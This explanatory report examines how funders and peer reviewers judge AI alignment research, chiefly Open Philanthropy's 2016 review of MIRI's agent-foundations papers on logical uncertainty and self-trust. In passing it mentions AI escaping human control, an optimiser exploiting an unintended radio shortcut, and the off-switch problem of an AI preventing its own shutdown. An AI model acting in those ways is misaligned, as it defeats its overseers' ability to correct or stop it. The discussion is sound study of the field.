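# How funders and peer reviewers judge AI alignment research from outside its framework

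## What it means to judge alignment research from outside its framework

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. The worry behind it goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose should be sure it is the one they really want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly defines alignment as whether AI systems behave as humans intend. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds such research, splits the goal into two engineering problems: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them.

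Researchers disagree about what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three uses of the word. Some researchers mean that a system reliably does the tasks people give it. Others mean that it does not worsen social harms such as discrimination or misinformation. A third group is concerned with very capable future systems that might pursue their own goals and escape human control. These priorities can conflict. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about a takeover may not want without extra safeguards.

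Jha and colleagues add that the disagreement is partly about facts. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. This doesn't quite follow, since a person can think a takeover possible and still put present harms first. Even so, much of the disagreement is about what will happen in the future, and no single paper can settle that.

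In this report, a *framework* is a set of premises about what the alignment problem is and what would count as progress on it. An *agenda* is a programme of research questions that people choose under a framework. Researchers in a mature science mostly share one framework. *My research agenda in agent foundations* repeats a common description of alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its basic objects of study are still unclear and confusion is normal.

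### Theory first, or test as you go

The first of two frameworks that recur in this report comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had turned to full-time technical research the year before. The paper calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and argues that good behaviour in tests can't justify much confidence that it will. Its example is an evolutionary algorithm meant to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A much more capable system would find stranger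 shortcuts, with more at stake.

Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of exactly what problem an AI system has to solve and exactly why that particular system should solve it. The second question must wait until somebody can build such a system. Researchers can study the abstract problem now, much as Claude Shannon described ideal chess play in terms of game trees in 1950, although nobody could search a full tree. *Agent foundations*, MIRI's agenda of finding mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should reason and decide, grows out of this view. One of its topics is *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove or refute.

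The other framework starts from the learning systems that companies already train. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's version and state its premises. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and think AI that automates research could speed up progress further. They also assume rough continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not leap far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort. If so, researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and catch false assumptions. The methods then have to work only for the next few steps up in scale, not for an arbitrarily capable AI. Shah and colleagues grant that some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they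 doubt those will be ready in time.

The two positions differ on how much time remains and on whether small, visible failures will come before large ones. Soares and Fallenstein expected their theory to help whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. Shah and colleagues see a short deadline as a reason to prefer methods that people can apply quickly to current models.

The camps are also very unequal in size. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the research firm Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimising their output. For agent foundations it listed ten outputs in a year. These figures are rough, because Arb spent only a couple of hours on each of about 70 agendas, according to its *Methodology* page. But in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*,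 Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned their March 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University for about 35 people, which also suggests a small field. A group that small can hardly review its own work independently, so the people who judge its work will usually hold other premises or have never thought about alignment at all.

### Who judges, and what they decide

Philanthropic funders decide whether a project gets money, how much and for how long. The best known in this field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the training programme MATS in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, its trainees there process incoming proposals, interview outside experts and pitch neglected projects to people who might take them on. For *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025, Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest,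 which left little room to explain an unfamiliar premise, and then invited strong applicants to write a full proposal.

Government programmes make the same kind of decision through a more formal process. In the first round of its Alignment Project, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, using a £27 million fund that included £5.6 million from OpenAI. It screened every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals in depth. The initial screening eliminated roughly seven in eight applications, and judging relevance requires some view of what the problem is.

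Much alignment work never reaches conference or journal referees. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a small conference journal for alignment research, argues that conceptual and mathematically abstract work still lacks a suitable academic venue, so a lot of it appears on internet forums. It also reports complaints from both sides. Some academics find alignment work sloppy and uninformed by earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academic work slow and incremental and think it avoids the hard problems. It argues that many of these complaints contain substantial truth but are often misdirected.

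### Three questions inside one verdict

Whether a piece of research is any good is really three questions, and they call for different knowledge.

Someone outside the framework can judge whether the work is sound and difficult. For example, a logician who has never heard of AI risk can check a proof and say how hard it was to find.

A referee can judge whether a paper makes progress by the standards of its own framework. Soares and Fallenstein, for instance, ask for a formal statement of the learning problem faced by an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. A referee who thinks such a statement would be useless can still judge whether a paper gets closer to one, but only after learning the framework well enough to know what the authors were looking for.

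Whether the framework is worth pursuing depends on how people will build advanced AI, how soon, and whether a theory of ideal reasoning would describe the result. Skill in logic gives no special authority on these questions. Having written the framework's papers gives less authority than one might think, because researchers who doubt its premises tend not to join the agenda.

A paper's technical quality can differ from its value to the agenda. A theorem may be correct and difficult without bringing the agenda any nearer its goal, and a clumsy paper may contain the definition that everyone was missing. In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy at least asked about the agenda's relevance separately from its progress. Readers can't tell from a journal's decision alone whether the referees were judging a paper's technical quality or its value to the agenda.

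### Why good papers may not settle the matter

A crude formula shows how much hangs on the premises:

value of an agenda = probability that its premises hold × how much the work helps if they do

Suppose, as an invented example, that an insider and an outsider read the same papers on a research agenda and think equally well of them. Both rate how much the agenda would help if its premises were true at 0.4, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (solves the problem). The insider gives the premises a probability of 0.5, so the agenda is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the insider. The outsider gives them only 0.05, so it is worth 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the outsider, a tenfold gap that comes entirely from their disagreement about the premises.

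Better papers will not close the gap between the insider's and the outsider's valuations. If the next batch doubles the help to 0.8, the insider's value rises to 0.40 and the outsider's to 0.04, still a ratio of ten to one. Even if the agenda succeeded completely, with help at 1, the outsider would value it at 0.05, a quarter of the insider's current 0.20.

Two people can disagree widely about a framework without either holding an extreme view on any one of its assumptions. Suppose a theory-first framework needs three things to be true: the theory arrives in time, the first advanced systems are the kind it describes, and testing alone would have missed the danger. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming the ones before it are true, gets 0.51 for all three together. Someone who gives each 0.37 gets 0.05.

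The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It gives no value to work that turns out useful even though the premises fail. If that value is 0.03 in the example, the insider's total becomes 0.215 and the outsider's 0.0485, so the ratio between them shrinks to a little over four. The formula also scores each agenda as if no others existed. A contributor to *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a 2017 post on the blog of Victoria Krakovna, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper with Shah. According to the post, which uses MIRI's work as the example, a line of research is worth pursuing if it covers reasonable assumptions that nobody else is exploring. By that reasoning, an outsider who values the agenda at 0.02 can still sensibly fund some of it.

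### Mismatch, disagreement and noise

An outsider's verdict on a piece of work is a *mismatched judgement* if it rests on a misreading of what the work claims, or on a test that its authors never set out to meet. A negative verdict is an *informed disagreement* if the outsider still holds it once they can state the work's aim to its authors' satisfaction.

To tell a mismatched judgement from a real disagreement, the evaluator restates what the work claims and what it is for before arguing, and the author accepts or corrects the restatement. If the correction removes the objection, the judgement was mismatched. If the author accepts the restatement and the objection stands, the disagreement is real.

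*Review noise* is the variation in verdicts that comes from which reviewers an editor or funder happened to pick. Detecting it takes at least two sets of reviewers on the same work. For the first issue of their proceedings, the ILIAD organisers gave each submitter two papers to review, at random, and people often ended up with work outside their expertise. This makes both noise and mismatched judgements more likely. The two are easy to confuse, even when every reviewer is consistent. If one reviewer in ten is an insider, a paper's verdict may depend on whether an insider is picked.

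The restatement test gives a less clear result when a reviewer understands the work fully and still finds it pointless. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, describes something close to this case in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). People ask what experiments the field's researchers plan, and sometimes imply that a field without any has lost touch with reality. Altair likens the question to a request for a soldered prototype. The work consists of finding the right mathematical objects and proving theorems about them, and Altair thinks researchers already have enough data about agents but lack understanding of it. "Where are the experiments?" is a mismatched judgement if it is meant as a complaint about how the work proceeds.

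A long comment below the essay, from a reader who does not work on AI safety, is harder to classify. The reader suspects that Altair divides the world into smart agents, to which the theory applies, and everything else, to which it does not, but admits in a footnote to finding it hard to believe that Altair thinks so. Because the critic doubts this restatement, it does not pass the test. The critic makes a sounder objection to Altair's use of the history of computer science, where Alan Turing worked out a theory of computation largely by thinking. The critic replies that computation may be a rare case of an idea that formalises neatly, that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that a theory of agents can be checked against humans and existing AI models. Altair expects the theorems to help people build safe systems one day, so it is fair to judge the work on whether they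 will apply to real systems. Another commenter listed concepts that began in pure thought, including Einstein's, and the critic replied that experiments had then sorted the good ideas from the bad. By then they were disagreeing about the framework itself, which a better restatement would not have resolved.

If the reviewer restates the aim, including what the theorems are for, and Altair accepts every word, but the reviewer still calls the work pointless, the disagreement is informed. In terms of the formula, the reviewer has put one of the two factors near zero, most likely the probability of the premises. The reviewer may still be wrong, since an outsider's guess about how advanced AI will turn out may be no better than an insider's. Authors can also abuse the test, because they can always claim that the critic has not understood. Where that looks likely, a colleague who shares the framework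 could judge the restatement instead.

Such a reviewer can still say whether the proofs hold and whether they answer the agenda's question, but a funder who asks only for an overall score won't receive those judgments.

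## How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016

Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for years, and those conversations were part of the reason they took up AI risk as a cause. In 2016 they had to decide how much money MIRI should get. They settled on $500,000, in a grant that Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates to August of that year. (Good Ventures is the foundation that set up Open Philanthropy together with the charity evaluator GiveWell.)

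Three people made the main judgements: Nick Beckstead, a programme officer for scientific research, who led the investigation; Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director. They wanted to know how relevant agent foundations was to reducing the risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Open Philanthropy tried to answer these questions mainly through detailed reviews of individual papers. Such reviews are a natural way to measure progress, but relevance depends on the whole agenda, and a technical paper may contain very little about why anyone should want its result.

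### How the five results were chosen

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether the next person MIRI hired would be likely to contribute much. It also wanted to avoid older work, because MIRI might have done some of it with Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy technical adviser who could have ended up judging his own research.

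Both constraints are sensible, but they limit what the sample can show. Open Philanthropy used recent results by newer staff to judge both what the next hire might accomplish and how far MIRI had taken its agenda as a whole. The results are good evidence for the first judgment but weaker evidence for the second.

The list is slightly uncertain, because Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, remembered a different top five. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) counted two of the reviewed papers as a single result and included a paper on the "grain of truth" problem that was not in the review. (In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the other players really do.) That paper built on a tool that MIRI researchers had developed with Christiano, so the rule about conflicts of interest may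 explain why it was left out. This is a guess, since Open Philanthropy's account does not mention the paper.

### What the five results are about

All five belong to *highly reliable agent design* (HRAD), MIRI's name for the part of agent foundations that Open Philanthropy reviewed. Paper 1 deals with reflective reasoning, which means reasoning reliably about computations similar or identical to one's own. The other four deal with logical uncertainty.

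In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked with a theorem prover for a system called higher-order logic, or HOL. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a mathematical statement only if it can check every step of the proof. Suppose a computer system may replace its own code, but only with a version that it can prove safe. The new version will also rely on proofs when it approves its own successor, so the old version has to trust proofs it has never seen. That requires the step from "there is a proof of X" to "X is true". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot justify that step for all its own proofs.

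Fallenstein and Kumar put a copy of HOL inside HOL. An earlier theorem had shown that whatever the inner copy can prove is true in every model of it (a mathematical structure that the statements could describe). They build one particular model and show that statements about it match statements in the outer logic. So if the inner copy proves X, then X is true in that model and therefore holds in the outer logic. The construction requires assuming that a certain enormous infinite set exists. The inner copy cannot use the same assumption, so one such set gives only one level of trust. A hierarchy of larger and larger sets lets a system approve successors that approve successors in turn.

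MIRI's blog post *New paper* (2015) explains why Fallenstein and Kumar did the work. Few people had built verification systems that model themselves, and researchers who worked only on theory might misjudge where the engineering problems lay. Fallenstein and Kumar did run into difficulties that the earlier theory had not revealed.

**Paper 2: the best guess a fast program can make.** The reviewers saw an unfinished draft of this paper. A later version, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), explains the idea with a bet about a car's number plate. A friend claims that 7614829 is not prime and offers you odds of ten to one. You can't factor the number in your head, but you know that about one in 16 numbers of that size is prime, and you can see that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That raises the chance to a little over one in five, so the bet is worth taking. You would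 lose, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. The number plate gave you all the information you needed, so your uncertainty came only from your limited ability to calculate.

To make this exact, let *f(x)* be 1 if the answer to question *x* is yes and 0 if it is no, and let *P(x)* be the probability that an algorithm gives to yes. Kosoy calls *P* optimal if it runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that it stays fast as the questions get longer, and if for every other polynomial-time algorithm *Q*:

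average of (*P(x)* − *f(x)*)² ≤ average of (*Q(x)* − *f(x)*)² + a negligible amount

No other fast algorithm makes noticeably better guesses than *P*. Kosoy proves that such estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. For instance, under certain assumptions, the answer is yes for about 30% of the questions to which *P* gives a probability near 30%.

**Paper 3: respecting logical relations.** *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) starts from the usual rules for giving probabilities to mathematical statements. Every theorem gets probability 1, and if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. But a true statement about a program's output is itself a theorem, since running the program proves it. The rules therefore require certainty about the output of every program that finishes, which doesn't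 help someone who lacks the computing power to run the program.

Earlier work required only that the probabilities obey the rules in the limit. An algorithm could meet that standard while giving arbitrary numbers until it found a proof. The new paper also constrains the probabilities along the way. Suppose a fast program can list groups of three statements, and exactly one statement in each group is provably true, although the proofs may be far too long to find. The sum of the three probabilities that the algorithm assigns to the *n*th group at step *n* must approach 1 as *n* grows. To pass, an algorithm has to learn the pattern without waiting for the proofs.

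**Paper 4: learning from statistics.** In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) ask how to predict the results of computations that take too much computing to run, after seeing the results of many easier ones. For example, someone who can't calculate a very distant digit of π should still assign about a 10% probability to its being a 7. Their method learns which forecasters in a pool to trust, which is difficult because the answers to harder questions take longer and longer to arrive.

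In one of the paper's examples, a fair coin toss determines the answer to the first question, a second toss the answers to the next ten, a third the next hundred, and so on. Forecasters learn each result only after answering every question that depends on it. The best forecast is always 50%, which loses 0.25 points per question when the penalty is the square of the error. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses nothing when the coin lands heads and 1 point per question when it lands tails. If the first three tosses are tails and the fourth is heads, then after 1,111 questions the gambler has lost 111 points and a forecaster who always says 50% has lost about 278. The lead will keep changing like this, so total scores can't identify the better forecaster. The paper's algorithm instead compares forecasters only on questions chosen so that they learn the answer to each before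 answering the next. If the pool contains a forecaster who makes the best possible predictions on some series of questions, the algorithm eventually matches that forecaster on the series, though it may take extremely long.

**Result 5: beliefs as market prices.** MIRI had not written this result up when the review began. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. It requires prices at which no trading strategy that a fast program could compute can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum. Suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for later and later digits. A trader who kept selling them would pay out on about one in ten and gain 40 cents a share on average, so the trader's profit would grow without limit. The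 price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

The same requirement makes the prices follow logical relations, so logical induction covers the subjects of both Paper 3 and Paper 4. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced logical induction in September, after the grant decision, and describes the algorithm as computable but inefficient.

### Two groups of reviewers

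The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of Papers 1 to 4. They knew AI safety well, but they also had their own research direction. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on preventing accidents in machine learning systems (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy was comparing MIRI's agenda with other work it might support, including some its advisers had recently argued for in print.

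Open Philanthropy says it also commissioned eight external reviewers, of whom seven were computer science professors and one was a graduate student. But its own assignments add up to seven, with one for Paper 1, because it struggled to find anyone with the right background, and two each for Papers 2, 3 and 4. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews, which matches the assignments for the three papers it covers. Soares and MIRI's announcement repeat the figure of eight. Perhaps one reviewer never delivered, or two people worked on one review, but nothing on record confirms either explanation.

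| Result | Reviews by advisers or staff | External reviews | Reviews made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trusting one's own proofs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Best guess of a fast program | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Respecting logical relations | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Learning from statistics | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Beliefs as market prices | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 9 |

MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep Result 5 confidential at the time, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) had presented Papers 3 and 4 as two halves of one problem, still to be joined. Result 5 joined them, but the external reviewers could not see it, and each review form covered a single paper. These reviewers could therefore judge each paper fairly and still have little idea of its purpose.

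### What each group was asked

Beckstead explained the division of labour to Soares in an email before the reviews. External reviewers would assess whether the argument was reasonable and how novel, hard to obtain and significant the results were. "Significant" meant improving the understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations. The external reviewers were not asked to judge whether the results reduced AI risk. The advisers would judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda itself, and then how useful further results of this kind would be for addressing AI risk.

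In principle this separates the technical quality of the work, its progress within its own framework and the value of the framework, but the forms show where the separation could fail. The external form included one sentence saying that the authors believed their results "shed light on standards for good reasoning under deductive limitations". For Papers 1 and 4 the form also linked to a MIRI blog post, but the published forms for Paper 3 have no link. The quoted sentence doesn't explain what such standards are for, or whether a standard that no real computer could meet would count as progress. Someone who works on learning algorithms or probability will apply a standard from their own field, probably that an algorithm should run in reasonable time. A low mark for significance for that reason would be a mismatched judgement, and several reviewers did complain that the algorithms were impractical.

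Open Philanthropy's form also asked reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results. The sample answers ranged from a month's work for a graduate student to six months for one of the few people in the field who could do it. An outsider can answer this question, but difficulty is a poor measure of a paper like Paper 3, whose main contribution is a definition, because a good definition often looks easy once somebody has written it down. Neither external reviewer of Paper 3 estimated the difficulty.

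On their more detailed form, the advisers had to explain how MIRI connected the paper to AI risk, whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, and how much the paper would help if it was. At the end they compared the work with other approaches to safe AI, considering how likely it was to be relevant and how important it would be if it was. Those are the two factors in the crude formula for an agenda's value. Two other questions were about how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant to the safety of "future ML [machine learning] systems". This wording assumes that the systems that matter will use machine learning, which was one of the things the advisers had to estimate.

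Asking a reviewer to state MIRI's purpose resembles the restatement test for mismatched judgements, but nobody confirmed the reviewers' answers. One adviser left the question blank for Paper 3, and another said their answer for Paper 4 was partly speculation. Open Philanthropy does not describe any step where MIRI could correct the answers, and MIRI drafted its comments on the reviews after the grant decision.

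Dewey's work was a partial safeguard. Apart from the paper reviews, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safer AI, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers then spent a full day discussing the quality and relevance of the research. A discussion like that can clear up misreadings, but it can also lead people who think poorly of the papers to think less of the agenda. Open Philanthropy published only its main conclusions, so outsiders can't check which happened.

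### What the review found

Both groups of reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of Paper 1. Its external reviewer considered it impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done, but there was no second external review to show how much of that praise was review noise. Opinions of Paper 2 were very mixed. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

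Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how much work the papers represented in total. According to its summary, they thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years, and a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This was an unflattering estimate for four papers by seven authors, plus a fifth result. The estimate covers only the amount of work, not whether MIRI had picked a problem worth solving.

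The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some felt that solutions could help but would be hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years through deep learning (the training of large neural networks).

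Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative because some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

### Why it gave $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had enough in reserve to cover a little more than a year. Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had reservations about the research, but gave several reasons for not refusing altogether.

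One reason to make a grant was that Open Philanthropy doubted its own assessment. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and people clearly qualified to judge its work were hard to find. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longest, also tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy thought this might reflect a deeper understanding, in which case some of the other advisers' scepticism was probably misplaced. But Christiano had also worked with MIRI's researchers, and outsiders could not tell whether his optimism came from understanding or from an existing sympathy for their approach. If the research was better than it seemed, a grant could matter a great deal, because MIRI was unlikely to attract much money from traditional sources.

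Open Philanthropy also wanted a larger and more varied group of people working on AI safety. It thought MIRI brought in careful technical researchers without drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI companies. MIRI was unusually worried about catastrophic accidents and unusually pessimistic about general safety measures. Open Philanthropy saw a benefit in having some researchers concentrate on how the standard approaches could fail, and that benefit doesn't depend on MIRI being right.

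The research might also improve. Most of MIRI's researchers were fairly recent hires, and MIRI rated Result 5 above its earlier work. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda, closer to current machine learning, but had done too little work on it to review. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether MIRI would have any particular advantage there.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that had nothing to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, shared many of the funder's values and could use the money immediately. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more, which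 it thought justified a "participation grant", though not for the full amount.

However, Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced by MIRI's core work after much effort to understand the case for it. It complained that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, which had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and, apart from one recent hire, almost no hands-on experience with machine learning.

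Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its attitude. This was close to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field, but it warned readers not to infer that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* adds that Open Philanthropy had made few grants in the area, so a larger sum might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to what the reviewers thought of the papers.

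Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and planned a deeper reassessment after two. By then it would probably want a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the research it had reviewed, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit from MIRI's work. It reconsidered in 2017, sooner than planned.

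## MIRI's forecasts and its reply to the reviewers

Before Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's papers to the external reviewers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict their verdicts. Beckstead wrote that the predictions might help the funder interpret the results. He suggested four possible answers: good, bad, "meh" and "I don't know what this is". Soares gave odds on the first three, but warned that he hadn't thought too hard about the numbers.

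| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* (then *Uniform Coherence*) | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two lukewarm reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Unpublished; opinions "very mixed" |
| The theorem-prover paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |

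Nobody asked the reviewers to choose one of these words, so the last column is an interpretation of their written reviews, which Open Philanthropy published for three of the four papers. On that interpretation, Soares was right to expect a lukewarm reception, and he came close to predicting the reviewers' wording. He thought most readers of *Inductive Coherence* would find it well written and correct but would not see what problem it solved. One reviewer gave five reasons why the model was not much use, but said the paper was clear and its theorems seemed correct.

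He was much too pessimistic about the theorem-prover paper. He expected most reviewers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss the project as impossible because of Gödel's theorems. The only external reviewer understood it well, called it "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

Soares also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws, although he thought some reviewers might wrongly believe they had. One reviewer found several real gaps in the proof of the main theorem in *Asymptotic Convergence*.

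A simple way to score such forecasts is to give the verdict that came true the value 1 and the others 0, then add up the squared differences from the forecast probabilities. A lower score is better. Soares scores 0.24 on each review of *Inductive Coherence*, about 0.75 on each review of *Asymptotic Convergence* and about 1.30 on the theorem-prover paper. His average over the five reviews is 0.66, while giving each verdict a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.67. If one review of *Asymptotic Convergence* is counted as "meh" instead of "bad", his average improves to 0.57. Five reviews are too few to show whether he was a good forecaster.

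A more serious limitation of the forecasts was that Soares gave only one set of odds for each paper. Open Philanthropy needed two sets, one for the reviewers' verdicts if the paper was real progress and one for their verdicts if it was not. To use invented numbers, if reviewers said "meh" about 60% of papers that were real progress and 70% of papers that weren't, a funder who thought a paper had a 50% chance of being real progress would lower that only to 46% on hearing "meh". MIRI roughly held that the two chances were close, since it expected reviewers to be unimpressed unless they had much more discussion with its staff than they had time for. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews. Beckstead had invited Soares to suggest one. Soares came closest when he remarked that an afternoon's conversation would raise the advisers' opinion of the theorem-prover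 paper's importance a bit.

### Why MIRI expected good results to look easy

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy saw excerpts from an email by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, about how the institute worked. Soares reprinted them with his reply. Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI safety mainly looked like progress in conceptual clarity, and used the off switch as an example. People start by joking that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. Next they recognise a definite open problem called *utility indifference*, which is to design a system that has nothing to gain from causing or preventing its own shutdown. Then somebody solves the problem for a machine with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works with real machine learning. The first proposal, by Stuart Armstrong, failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot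 of progress because anyone who had seen it would know not to build such a system before fixing the flaw.

Yudkowsky expected the techniques eventually used in a safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. He predicted that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, he thought, it was probably because MIRI was still confused about the subject.

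The view that easy results are a good sign and hard results are a symptom of confusion is plausible as a description of how useful definitions come about. But it puts a funder in an awkward position, because no result can then count against the agenda. Yudkowsky did offer something outsiders can check. In his view, most of the benefit comes from posing problems so clearly that other people can see they are open, so a funder could ask how many researchers outside MIRI had taken up a problem after reading about it. The external reviewers' form included a question about who else was pursuing similar questions, but none about whether the paper had shown the reviewer a problem worth pursuing.

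### The gaps in the proof

In *Asymptotic Convergence*, Garrabrant and colleagues aim to prove that their algorithm would eventually predict as well as the best possible forecaster. Part of the proof must rule out the chance that the best forecaster falls far behind a rival through bad luck. Mathematicians usually treat the gap between two forecasters' scores as a gambler's winnings in a game that doesn't favour the gambler, and show that large winnings are improbable. For example, someone who bets $1 on each of 100 fair coin tosses has only about a 0.2% chance of finishing at least $30 ahead.

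This argument requires that the gambler know nothing about the next toss except what earlier tosses reveal, and one external reviewer thought the proof broke this condition. The paper's algorithm compares forecasters on a selected run of questions, and the length of the run depends on the answers. The reviewer noticed that the paper's record of the game so far could also reveal whether the run continued. This might hint at the next answer, and the next bet might then no longer be fair.

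The proof also has to fix, before the game starts, the size of the winnings it rules out. The paper instead used a quantity that depended on the results. The reviewer gave an extreme case: if the target is whatever the gambler ends up winning, the gambler is certain to reach it. The reviewer suggested first proving the bound for every fixed value. The paper also asserted, without proof, that its records formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before it.

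The reviewer concluded that the validity of the results "cannot be established", but suspected that the authors could fix the proof with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote a short clarifying note, which Soares says confirms that the records depend only on earlier answers and do form a Markov chain. His reply does not mention the moving target, for which the reviewer had already supplied a fix. The reviewers had read the second version of the paper, and Garrabrant and colleagues posted the fourth on 7 September 2016.

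The other external reviewer also complained of "hand-waving" and asked for more rigorous proofs. This criticism therefore did not depend on which expert Open Philanthropy picked, and neither reviewer needed an opinion about AI risk to make it.

### Why not use the standard method?

The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why the authors had ignored the simplest algorithm in the field, the *exponentially weighted average* forecaster. It gives every forecaster in a pool a weight and predicts the weighted average of their forecasts:

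weight of a forecaster = e^(−η × the forecaster's total loss so far)

Here η is a positive number that sets how quickly the method penalizes mistakes. The reviewer thought the method should handle delayed answers as well as any other algorithm.

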